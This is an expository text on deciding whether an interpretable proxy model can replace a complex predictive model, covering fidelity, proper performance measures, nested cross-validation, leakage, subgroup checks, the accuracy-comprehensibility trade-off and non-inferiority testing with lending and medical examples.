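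Making a surrogate more faithful can make it less accurate. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) describes two experiments that trained student networks on increasing numbers of artificial images labelled by a teacher. Fidelity rose in both, but accuracy on test images fell in one and rose slightly in the other. When a student and teacher have the same design, the student can generalize better because it copies the teacher imperfectly.

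If the bank uses predicted risks and not just yes-or-no answers, it should measure fidelity on the risks. If one model gives a borrower a 51% risk of default and another gives 99%, the models agree at a cut-off of 50%, but those risks would justify very different interest rates. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) compares surrogates with the original models by the average difference in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the event happens. The difference was 0.126 for surrogates built by a language model and 0.186 for those built by a human analyst. If the original model gives a patient a 20% risk, a surrogate that was too high by these amounts would give about 22% or 23%.

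### Choosing the performance measure

Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed default and a wrongly refused applicant. Suppose the 310 borrowers on whom only the complex model is right are all defaulters whom proxy A would approve, and the 250 on whom only A is right are all good borrowers whom the complex model would refuse. If a missed default costs nine times as much as a lost good loan, switching to A costs the bank as much as losing 2,540 good loans (310 × 9 − 250). If the error types are reversed, switching saves the bank as much as 1,940 good loans (250 × 9 − 310), although the gap in accuracy is 0.6 points in both cases.

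| Measure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of yes-or-no predictions that are right | The costs of different errors |
| AUC | How often a defaulter gets a higher predicted risk than a borrower who repaid | Whether the predicted risks are too high or too low |
| Calibration | Whether, for example, 10% of borrowers with a predicted risk of 10% default | How well the model separates good borrowers from bad |
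| Log loss | The average of −ln(probability given to what actually happened) | The costs of different errors |
| Net benefit | Correct alarms minus false alarms, weighted by their cost | Performance at other cut-offs |

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reviewed 32 measures for yes-or-no outcomes. They call a measure proper if, on average, no model can score better on it than one that gives the true probabilities. Log loss is proper, and it penalizes overconfidence heavily. If a borrower defaults, a predicted risk of 10% adds 2.3 to the total and a predicted risk of 1% adds 4.6. AUC is proper in a weaker sense, because it depends only on the order of the risks. If a bank divided every predicted risk by 100, it would approve almost everyone, but the AUC would not change.

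Accuracy is improper at most of the cut-offs that doctors use. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this by testing ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. They used a cut-off of 10%, which implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary major operation. The model's estimated risks were too low on average. Recalibration moved them closer to what happened but reduced accuracy at the cut-off, so an analyst who judged by accuracy would have kept the uncorrected model.

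They recommend net benefit for judging decisions:

net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*),

where *t* is the cut-off. Before recalibration, ADNEX flagged 414 women with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones, so its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9) = 0.44. Giving every woman the major operation would have scored 0.43. The model's AUC of 0.91 would not have told a hospital that the advantage at this cut-off was so small.

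A bank that approves or refuses loans at a fixed cut-off should therefore measure the gap in net benefit, while one that sets interest rates from predicted risks needs log loss and a calibration plot. It should also recalibrate both models on validation data before comparing them. Logistic recalibration keeps borrowers in the same order of risk, and for a scorecard it changes only the table that converts points into probabilities, so the proxy stays as readable as before. Van Calster and colleagues warn most strongly against F1, the only one of the 32 measures to fail both of their main criteria, partly because it ignores correctly cleared cases. Gaps in F1, including those in the earlier comparison on seven public datasets, are therefore a poor guide to what a lender would lose.

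### Keeping the test cases unseen

A bank with millions of loans can set aside 10,000 for a single final test. A hospital with 1,000 patients cannot spare so many, so it has to reuse them through cross-validation. If it tunes a model by cross-validation and reports the best score it found, that score will be too high, because the hospital picked it for being high. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) demonstrates this with a task on which the true performance was about 0.5. The best tuning score was too optimistic, especially on small datasets. Nested resampling, which Molnar and colleagues also recommend, gave the right answer. For a complex model and a proxy, it works like this:

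1. Divide the patients into five parts and set one aside.
2. Build both models from scratch on the other four parts. This includes choosing inputs and tuning, with a separate inner cross-validation for each model.
3. Record both models' predictions for the part set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other parts, then count the agreements and errors over all 1,000 patients.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the number of model fits in nested cross-validation as *K*(*JS* + 1), for *K* outer parts, *J* inner parts and *S* settings to try. Five outer parts, five inner parts and 50 settings mean 1,255 fits for each model. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues that this is usually more than an analyst needs to choose between classifiers. Optimistic scores don't harm that choice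 if they keep the models in the right order. But the replacement rule depends on the size of the gap between the scores, and the model with more settings to tune is likely to have the more inflated score.

Nested resampling also tests a method of building models rather than one finished model. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) notes that each outer round may select different settings. A hospital could therefore test five different scorecards, none of them quite the one its doctors will use.

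The analyst has to split the data to match how the bank or hospital will use the model. Baygin and colleagues point out that 600 brain recordings from 30 people are only 30 independent cases if the model will be used on new people. Similarly, a bank that lends to new customers should keep all of a borrower's loans on the same side of the split. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) compares several splits for a model that predicts when programmers will remove lines of code. The model's concordance, a version of AUC for the time until an event, was 0.83 when the researchers split the lines by file, about 0.75 when they kept together all lines added in the same change, and 0.72 when they tested on later data. Across five start dates, concordance on later data ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, so a bank should test on several later periods if it can.

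Testing on later data can also change the gap. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) assembled eight industrial datasets, including one on loan defaults, and tested models on cases that came after the training data. The methods ranked differently than they did with random splits, and XGBoost's lead shrank. In the test described earlier, a GAM also held up better than LightGBM on unfamiliar inputs.

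Fidelity does not reveal such changes. Eshbaugh trained a network and a linear surrogate on Californian house prices, leaving out the areas with the highest and lowest incomes. On ordinary test cases, the surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65, and its RMSE against actual prices was 0.199 higher than the network's. In the high-income areas, the network predicted prices less accurately and the surrogate's RMSE was 0.086 lower than the network's, but the surrogate's fidelity was almost the same.

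### How leaked information distorts the gap

Leakage occurs when a model learns from information it would not have in real use, such as the outcomes of the test cases. It can inflate one model's score more than the other's, which can create or hide a gap between them. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured the effect of leakage on eight datasets by running the same models with and without various mistakes.

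One mistake was to put copies of a fifth of the test cases in the training data. This raised the AUC of a random forest by 2.55 points on average but that of logistic regression by only 0.65, because a forest can come close to memorizing individual cases. If both models had a true AUC of 0.800, the forest would appear to have 0.8255 and the logistic regression 0.8065, so the bank would see a false lead of 1.9 points for the complex model.

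Another mistake favored the simple model instead. When Sharma added inputs of pure noise and chose the best inputs using all the outcomes, including those of the test cases, logistic regression gained about 2.5 points and the forest only 0.74. If both models had a true AUC of 0.800, logistic regression would appear to be ahead by about 1.8 points. These figures are averages for untuned models on mostly small datasets, and the effects varied widely. On a survey about extramarital affairs, where the outcome was hard to predict, the copied cases added an average of 3.57 points across the models. Loan defaults are also hard to predict, so a bank may see larger distortions than the averages suggest.

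Leakage has misled researchers about the value of complex models for predicting civil wars. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, checked 12 papers on the subject. They found errors in four, the only four that reported complex models beating logistic regression. After they corrected the errors, the complex models were no better in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

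In three of the four papers, the error involved how researchers filled in missing values. The fourth used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. A lender could make the same mistake by including the number of collections calls as an input, since most of those calls happen after a borrower stops paying.

Rubachev and colleagues found leakage in 11 of 100 public tabular datasets that researchers commonly use. One is the gesture data, which had the widest gap in the earlier comparison on seven datasets. Leakage may explain part of that gap, since a random split can put nearly identical moments of the same gesture in both the training and test data.

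### Checking groups separately

A small average gap can hide a group for which the proxy is much worse. Suppose that 500 of the bank's 10,000 borrowers have short credit histories. The results for proxy A could then look like this:

| | Short history (500) | Other borrowers (9,500) | All (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex model right | 400 (80.0%) | 8,100 (85.3%) | 8,500 (85.0%) |
| Proxy A right | 320 (64.0%) | 8,120 (85.5%) | 8,440 (84.4%) |
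| Gap (points) | 16.0 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Only the complex model right | 100 | 210 | 310 |
| Only the proxy right | 20 | 230 | 250 |
| Fidelity | 76.0% | 95.4% | 94.4% |

The proxy is slightly better for most borrowers but far worse for the 500 with short histories. High overall fidelity does little to rule out such a gap in a group this small. Even if A agreed with the complex model on 99% of all cases, the 100 disagreements could all fall among these 500 borrowers and make A 20 points less accurate for them.

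In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared the fidelity of several kinds of simple explanation model between sexes or racial groups. They found differences in data on income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. Fidelity for some disadvantaged groups was up to 21% below the average. Giving the groups equal weight in training reduced the differences in some cases but did not remove them.

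They also prove that a surrogate can misrepresent how fairly the complex model treats two groups. Suppose a bank's complex model approves 70% of men and 60% of women, while the surrogate approves 72% and 57%. The difference grows from 10 points to 15. If the bank uses the surrogate to explain the complex model, the complex model will look less fair than it is. If the bank replaces the complex model with the surrogate, the actual difference in approval rates will rise to 15 points.

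The bank should choose the groups before it sees the results, because among dozens of small groups a few will show a wide gap by chance. It also needs enough cases in each group to tell a real gap from a chance one. In a group of 50 borrowers, one changed prediction moves accuracy by 2 percentage points, more than three times the overall gap in the example.

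## The trade-off between accuracy and comprehensibility

Accuracy and comprehensibility trade off if people have to give up some of one to get more of the other. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) describes the trade-off as the situation in which no accurate model is interpretable. The Rashomon set then contains no model that the intended users can follow. Researchers disagree about how common this situation is.

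### Drawing the frontier

To draw the trade-off as a curve, an analyst first needs a measure of simplicity that a computer can calculate, such as the number of inputs. The analyst then finds the most accurate model at each level and plots the results. Bersimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, write the problem as

minimize *c*(*m*) subject to *L*(*m*) ≤ ℓ,

where *c*(*m*) is the error of model *m*, *L*(*m*) is its complexity and ℓ is the most complexity allowed. Solving this for every ℓ gives the Pareto frontier, the set of models that cannot become simpler without losing accuracy.

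Suppose a bank does this for scorecards and gets these invented results:

| Inputs allowed | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.760 |
| 5 | 0.780 |
| 10 | 0.785 |
| Boosted trees, no limit | 0.790 |

Going from a one-input scorecard to a five-input one raises AUC by 8 points, while going from five inputs to boosted trees raises it by only 1. The bank would therefore lose a lot of accuracy by using a very short scorecard, but that is no reason to use boosted trees. The trade-off curve also depends on the search program and the kind of model, so generalized additive models (GAMs) would give a different curve from scorecards.

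The size-penalized objective described earlier can miss parts of the frontier. Suppose the most accurate models with one, two and three inputs have errors of 30%, 26% and 20%. With a penalty of λ percentage points per input, the two-input model beats the one-input model only if λ is below 4, and beats the three-input model only if λ is above 6, so no penalty selects it. An analyst who knows how many inputs the users can handle should set that limit directly.

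*The Price of Interpretability* also proposes a measure of interpretability that captures more than a model's size. People usually take in a model one piece at a time, so Bertsimas and colleagues treat it as a series of steps and look at the error after each one. In their example, a linear model estimates a child's age as 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, with all quantities standardized. Its squared error is 0.25. Introducing height first gives a partial model with an error of 1.13. Introducing weight first gives an error of 4.74, worse than the 2.04 of a model with no inputs, because the weight term alone implies that heavier children are younger.

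They score a series of *K* steps as

γ*c*(*m*₁) + γ²*c*(*m*₂) + … + γᴷ*c*(*m*_K),

where a lower score means easier to follow. A large γ favours short models, and a small γ favours models whose early steps are already accurate. With γ = 1, starting with height scores 1.13 + 0.25 = 1.38 and starting with weight scores 4.99. Another model, built by choosing the best possible first step and then the best second step, has errors of 0.42 and 0.39. Its score of 0.81 is better, but its final error is higher than 0.25, so the teacher has to choose between an easy explanation and an accurate result.

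A few small changes to a simple model can achieve most of the accuracy gain of a more complex one. Bertsimas and colleagues started with a model that predicted Californian schools' test scores from the share of pupils with subsidized lunches. Its error was 0.122, compared with 0.095 for the best linear model using all ten inputs. Four small changes, which added three inputs and adjusted the weight on lunches, reduced the error to 0.097. This was 93% of the improvement possible with all ten inputs.

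Simplicity can also be measured in several ways at once. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) presents a method that searches for models that predict well and have few inputs, few interactions and few effects that change direction, such as a risk that falls with age and then rises. A single run produces a range of models for the analyst to choose from. In benchmarks, some matched or beat XGBoost and explainable boosting machines on both performance and these measures of simplicity. However, the measures are only counts, and a model can score well on all of them and still be hard to use.

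### The DARPA chart

The best-known picture of the trade-off is a chart that DARPA, the US military's research agency, published in the announcement of its Explainable Artificial Intelligence program. It shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin points out that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units.

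Charts like it also rank whole families of models by accuracy, usually with neural networks first, followed by ensembles, support vector machines, decision trees and linear models. But complexity varies within a family, since a decision tree can have three leaves or three thousand, and the accuracy ranking changes with the data. On the car ratings discussed earlier, a decision tree did far better than logistic regression.

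In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) used measurements to plot the trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which had previously been drawn without data. They trained five models to detect heart disease from patients' records and five to detect tumours in brain scans. They then showed medical students how each model presented a prediction and asked them to rate the explanation from 1 to 7. After exclusions, 100 students rated the heart models and 101 rated the brain models.

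| Model | Heart: accuracy | Heart: median rating | Brain: accuracy | Brain: median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63.4% | 4 | 44.5% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 73.9% | 6 | 58.0% | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82.3% | 3.5 | 65.7% | 3 |
| Random forest | 77.5% | 5 | 66.0% | 4 |
| Neural network | 84.4% | 2 | 89.5% | 2 |

The ratings form three groups instead of a smooth curve. Trees and forests rate highest, linear regression and the support vector machine are in the middle, and the neural network is last. Linear regression is both less accurate and rated lower than the decision tree, so replacing it with the tree involves no trade-off. An earlier version of the study, *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, used four datasets and also found that the trade-off was less gradual than the charts suggest and varied with the situation.

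The accuracy figures are poor evidence about what simple models can do. A linear model was right for 44.5% of the brain scans, but always answering "no tumour" would be right for 55%. The ratings have a problem too. Herm and colleagues suspect that the students rated the 100-tree forest nearly as well as a single tree because they didn't see all of its trees.

More fundamentally, the ratings measured how good people thought an explanation was, not whether they understood the model, and people can rate an explanation highly when it is clear but wrong. In a second experiment, 98 students rated explanations added to the brain-scan network. Highlighting the part of the scan that mattered for the prediction raised the median rating from 2 to 6, as high as the decision tree's on the heart data.

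### How general the trade-off is

Some people expect a trade-off almost everywhere. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review attributes it to the intrinsic characteristics of different kinds of model. Agarwal, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, argues that, in his formal framework, a more complex classifier can replace any simple one and be strictly better in both accuracy and fairness. But the improvement could be only a hundredth of a percentage point, and an analyst may not be able to find such a classifier from limited data. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarizes experiments on 16 drug-research tasks, in which ensembles were more accurate than trees and rule lists but the loss from using an interpretable model was limited.

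Rudin calls it a myth that the trade-off is necessary. She argues that it is often absent when the data are structured and the inputs are meaningful, and that the more interpretable model can even be more accurate. Her example is the New York project mentioned earlier, which predicted electrical grid failures. The data included free-text repair tickets, accounting records of cables going back to the 1890s, and reports from a new manhole inspection program. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team improved performance much more by interpreting its models and reprocessing the data, which also exposed false assumptions about how the data were generated. Rudin reports that the most accurate models at the end were sparse ones with meaningful inputs.

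This account shows why a fixed benchmark can undervalue an interpretable model, although the corrected data could help a complex model too. Rudin gives no figure for the improvement here, and the project depended on experts who could recognize mistakes. A bank that trains a scorecard once and never discusses it with its loan officers should not expect the same gain.

A third view is that the trade-off depends on the task and on the measure. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared models for two public services. One predicted which Portuguese students would fail, so that schools could tutor up to 25% of them. The other predicted which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect up to 25% of them. In both cases, the best complex and interpretable models had almost the same overall accuracy,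 89% and 88%. Among the quarter of cases each model ranked highest, both kinds of model had 77% precision for students, but for houses XGBoost had 85% and the best interpretable model had 78%. A county that can inspect only a quarter of its houses would therefore face a trade-off that does not show up in overall accuracy.

Users also differ in how much accuracy they would give up. In a survey reported in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (2020), about 80% of participants said they would accept a readable rule at a 4% relative loss of accuracy, and at least 30% would accept one at a 25% loss. If the black box were 85% accurate, these rules would be about 82% and 64% accurate. These are stated preferences, and people may value a rule less after trying to use it.

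### Whether people understand simple models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. The researchers varied whether the model used two inputs or eight, and whether participants could see its weights. They chose apartments and weights so that nearly all the predictions were the same in every version, which means differences in behaviour came from how the model looked.

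The first experiment, with 1,250 people, went like this:

1. Each person practised on ten apartments, and saw the model's prediction and the actual price of each.
2. For each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict.
3. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.
4. The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it added $350,000 per bathroom however few bedrooms there were.

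People who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions most accurately. They were no more likely to follow those predictions than people shown the eight-input black box, although on ordinary apartments everyone would have done better, on average, by following the model. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's mistaken price than people who could not. Repeating the experiment with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth gave similar results.

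The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from unusual apartments. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with a transparent model corrected its mistakes better than those in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments nearly eliminated the difference between transparent and opaque models. Transparency therefore doesn't have to make people worse at catching errors, but they may need a prompt to look at the case itself. The participants were members of the public who were new to the model, so a loan officer with years of practice might do better.

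People who saw the model's eight weights were the worst at guessing its predictions, behind even those who saw no weights. A short, linear, fully visible model can therefore be harder to use than a black box that people have watched for ten examples.

Bell and colleagues found something similar when they surveyed people who worked in relevant fields, 168 in education and 168 in real estate. Each participant saw one interpretable model (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one black box, with or without SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs. Participants tried to predict the model's output for a student or house and to name the model's most important input. On average, they did no better with the interpretable models on either task, and found them more confusing. With decision trees, many chose the input at the top or bottom of the diagram as the most important,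 despite instructions to the contrary.

This result doesn't show that the two kinds of model are equally easy to understand. Each person did each task only once per model, and failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove that the true difference is small. Everyone, including those with a black box, saw a summary of which inputs mattered most overall. A teacher could use that summary and common sense to guess that the model would predict "fail" for a student with several past failures, without understanding the model. Bell and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants misread the second task and named the input that mattered most for the case in front of them.

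Newer studies have tested GAMs, which are stronger proxies than linear models. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time, with a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. Some saw the curves of a GAM with six inputs, while others learned only that a model existed and that its average error was 80 bikes. The study also varied whether people could change the model's predictions, and letting them adjust a prediction by up to 50 bikes made them significantly more likely to use the model. Showing them the curves raised use only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant. Only 180 participants had to decide whether to use the model, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from the curves. Still, a bank that wants its staff to use a new model may gain more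 by letting them adjust its predictions than by showing them how it works.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested a kind of additive model in which an input's curve can depend on conditions set by other inputs. After reading standard instructions, 25 people, from novices to experts, each answered five warm-up questions about an artificial model, and 83.2% of their answers were correct. That is encouraging for such a flexible model, but people made mistakes even on the warm-up.

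### Why size is a poor stand-in for comprehension

An analyst can't judge comprehensibility by counting terms or leaves. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) measures the complexity of a linear model by the number and size of its weights. This measure is easy to compute and useful for comparing two versions of the same scorecard, but it doesn't account for what the inputs mean. A scorecard with five inputs such as "earlier delinquency" is easier to use than one with five statistical composites unfamiliar to loan officers.

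Counting a model's parts also doesn't show how they fit together. Bertsimas and colleagues present two decision trees that each use three splits to classify 50 iris flowers and make two mistakes. One tree separates the species fairly well at its first split, while the other makes little sense until the reader reaches the end. The count doesn't account for the reader's task either. People in Bell and colleagues' survey did well at naming a linear model's most important input but relatively badly at predicting its output. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) makes the general point in its subtitle, which calls transparency "necessary but insufficient for comprehensibility".

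### When GAM curves mislead

Readers can see each curve of a GAM separately, but they can't always interpret it separately. Suppose that among a bank's past borrowers, the balance owed (*x*₁) and the share of credit in use (*x*₂) always have the same value on a standardized scale. Two models then make identical predictions for all of them:

- Model A: risk score = 2*x*₁
- Model B: risk score = 5*x*₁ − 3*x*₂

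A borrower with both inputs at 1 gets 2 points from either model. Credit use has no effect in model A, while in model B using more credit appears to lower the risk. We can't tell from the data which model is right, but they give different scores to a new borrower who doesn't fit the pattern. With *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, model A gives 2 points and model B gives 5.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, explain the general problem, which statisticians call concurvity. If some function *h*₁(*x*₁) is nearly equal to another function *h*₂(*x*₂) throughout the data, then

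*f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) ≈ [*f*₁(*x*₁) + Δ*h*₁(*x*₁)] + [*f*₂(*x*₂) − Δ*h*₂(*x*₂)]

for any number Δ. The predictions hardly change, but the curves can take almost any shape. In the example, both functions are the inputs themselves and Δ is 3.

One test used artificial data in which three inputs directly affected the outcome. A GAM with those inputs had an error of 0.528. Replacing one of them with a closely related input gave an error of 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. An analyst who saw only the second model would credit the effect to the wrong input. Adding a penalty for correlated curves doesn't fully solve the problem, because the curves can still depend on each other nonlinearly. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that even without this problem, different settings can give GAMs with similar performance and visibly different curves.

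The curves still describe exactly what the model computes, so a bank can truthfully tell an applicant how many points her credit use added. But it can't conclude from them that reducing her credit use would make her less likely to default. It should also worry if an equally accurate GAM would give her a different reason. Zhang and colleagues favour showing experts several good models instead of one, so that the experts can use their knowledge of the subject to choose between them.

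### The argument from medical reliability

Some philosophers think comprehensibility matters less than this debate assumes, at least in medicine. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, attributes this view to Alex London and to Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, provided trials have shown them to be reliable and beneficial. On this view, a hospital should accept an opaque model that meets the same standard, and should not choose a less accurate one just because doctors can understand it.

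Grote replies that evidence about a model doesn't carry over to new hospitals as well as evidence from drug trials does. A hospital may treat different patients, label its data differently or use different cameras, and any of these can make a model fail. He cites a study of neural networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Many had high accuracy but relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Someone who could see what such a model relied on might catch this before it harmed a patient. He adds that doctors need to know when to overrule a model, which is hard if they can't tell whether its reasons agree with medical knowledge.

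Grote's first argument is the stronger one, though he accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work elsewhere. Defenders of the reliability view could answer that hospitals should test more widely, but medical datasets are often small and privacy rules limit sharing, so this may not be possible. The second argument needs evidence that doctors are better at overruling models they understand. In the apartment experiments, members of the public were worse at overruling a model they could understand, at least until something drew their attention to the unusual cases.

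Grote also doubts that restricting medicine to simple models is feasible. He prefers neural networks with some interpretable parts, such as one that examines mammograms by comparing cases as radiologists do. Like KernelICL, such a network is still a complex model. But his main examples are images, where simple models were never likely to match complex ones. For a risk score based on age and blood pressure, a scorecard may be just as accurate and reliable. If it is, the comparison with drugs gives a hospital no reason to prefer the black box.

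### What comprehensibility can buy, and how to check

*Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020) recommends judging explanations by whether they improve policy outcomes and not by how users perceive them. The same applies to an interpretable proxy. An organization should decide which of these benefits it wants and test for that one:

- **Predicting the model.** Give the intended users new cases and have them work out the model's output. Compare them with a group who have seen only examples of its predictions.
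- **Catching mistakes.** Include cases on which the model is known to be wrong, and count how often users correct it. Try asking for their own estimate first, or flagging unusual inputs.
- **Repairing data.** Keep a list of the errors that people find by reading the model, and measure how much correcting them improves predictions on unseen cases.
- **Giving reasons.** Change the input named in a refusal and confirm that the score moves as the explanation implies. Then refit the model on resampled data to see whether the same applicants still get the same reasons.
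- **Getting people to use the model.** Record how often staff follow it when they have a choice. Stated confidence is a weak substitute: in the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the transparent two-input model but followed it no more closely.
- **Making better decisions.** Assign staff at random to the proxy or the complex model, and compare the results of their decisions, such as losses on the loans they approve.

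## Deciding whether the gap is small enough

Under the replacement rule, a proxy can replace the complex model if it predicts "nearly as well". To apply the rule, a bank has to decide how much accuracy it would give up for a model its staff can understand, and then show that the proxy loses less than that. Medical researchers have a standard method for this, because they often need to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not much worse than the usual one.

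### Why a non-significant gap can still be large

Finding no significant difference between two models doesn't show that they are equally accurate, though it is commonly treated as if it did. Suppose a bank tests a complex model and a proxy on only 200 loans. The complex model is right on 170 and the proxy on 164, a gap of 3 points. The complex model alone is right on 16 loans, and the proxy alone on 10. If the models were equally accurate, each of these 26 loans would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 10 would happen about a third of the time. The gap is therefore not significant, but the true gap could plausibly be as large as 7 points.

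Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a result can be non-significant either because no meaningful difference exists or because the data are too few or too variable to reveal one. Researchers often overlook the second possibility. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test for a difference was non-significant. Only 23% used a suitable test with a limit fixed beforehand.

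A larger sample doesn't fix the shortcut. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* points out that no amount of data can show that a difference is exactly zero, because that would require an infinitely precise estimate. In a large enough test, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of language models with more than 11,000 paired trials, gives this as its reason for not testing against zero. A bank that relied on the shortcut would therefore accept bad proxies after small tests and reject good ones after large tests.

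### Margins, non-inferiority and equivalence

The remedy is to compare the gap with a margin, the largest gap the bank will accept as negligible. The bank has to fix the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise, if a proxy it liked lost by 1.4 points, it could set the margin at 1.5.

Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, set out the test for two classifiers scored on the same cases, and mention better interpretability as one reason to accept a slightly weaker model. With Δ for the margin, the two hypotheses are

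H₀: gap ≥ Δ (the proxy is unacceptably worse),

H₁: gap < Δ (the proxy is non-inferior).

The bank assumes H₀ and gives it up only if the data fit it badly. In practice, it calculates a one-sided 95% upper bound,

upper bound = gap + 1.645 × standard error,

and calls the proxy non-inferior if the bound is below Δ. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from one test sample to another. If the true gap were Δ or more, a proxy would pass this test at most about 5% of the time.

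Equivalence is a stronger claim than non-inferiority. It means that neither model is better than the other by Δ or more. To show it, the analyst runs two one-sided tests, one in each direction, which amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. *Through the looking glass* gives the example of generic drugs, whose manufacturers have to show that the copy's effect is neither weaker nor stronger than the original's. A bank replacing a model needs only non-inferiority, since it has no reason to reject a proxy that is more accurate than the original model.

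### Setting the margin

The margin should be the gap at which the cost of extra errors equals the value of having a model that people can follow. If every error costs about the same,

margin = yearly value of comprehensibility / (decisions per year × cost of one error).

Suppose a bank decides on 10,000 applications a year, and a wrong decision costs it $500 on average. It estimates that a model its staff can follow would save $50,000 a year, mostly in time spent working out reasons for refusals and checking the model. The margin is 50,000 / (10,000 × 500) = 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy. The estimate should include only benefits the bank has tested with the intended users, because the evidence on comprehension shows that a simple model doesn't guarantee them.

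This calculation can be badly wrong if errors have different costs. Suppose a missed default costs $900 and a lost good loan costs $100, which average $500 if both errors are equally common. In the extreme case above, where proxy A misses 310 more defaults but wrongly refuses 250 fewer good borrowers, switching to A would cost 310 × $900 − 250 × $100 = $254,000, about five times the $50,000 the bank saves by having a model it can understand. A bank with unequal costs should therefore set its margin at $5 per application, which is the $50,000 saving divided by 10,000 applications. In units of net benefit, where catching one default counts as 1, that is 5/900, or about 0.006.

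The margin also has an upper limit. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* explains that in a drug trial the margin should be smaller than the standard drug's proven advantage over a placebo. Otherwise a new drug could pass while being no better than a placebo. For a bank, the equivalent of a placebo is a rule that ignores the application, such as approving everyone. If 83% of borrowers repay, that rule is right 83% of the time. A complex model with 85% accuracy is only 2 points better, so with a margin of more than 2 points, approving everyone would pass as an acceptable replacement for the model.

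Some researchers choose a margin partly by what their test can detect. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, uses a margin of 2 points of accuracy throughout, because its measurements are uncertain by about a point on each side and a paired comparison could not detect a smaller difference. It recommends a smaller margin for anyone whose wrong actions cost much more than a human review. A test's precision limits which margins the analyst can use, but it doesn't make a 2-point loss acceptable. If the costs imply a margin of half a point, the analyst needs more test cases.

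People affected by the model may also disagree about the margin. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* notes that patients and doctors disagree about which differences matter. The bank's $500 leaves out the harm to a refused applicant, who may also value a clear reason more than the bank does. Tomek and colleagues accept that the choice of margin is subjective and ask researchers to state and justify it so that others can challenge it.

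### Proxies A and B

The two proxies in the 10,000-loan example have the same accuracy, but they disagree with the complex model on very different numbers of loans. To find the standard error of the gap, give each loan a score of 1 if only the complex model is right, −1 if only the proxy is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap, and its standard error is

√((disagreement − gap²) / *n*),

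where disagreement is the share of loans on which exactly one model is right. With a margin of one point, the results are:

| | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the complex model right | 310 | 1,060 |
| Only the proxy right | 250 | 1,000 |
| Gap (points) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Standard error (points) | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Chance of so uneven a split if equally accurate | 1.3% | 19% |
| One-sided 95% upper bound (points) | 0.99 | 1.35 |
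| Significantly worse? | Yes | No |
| Non-inferior? | Yes | Not shown |

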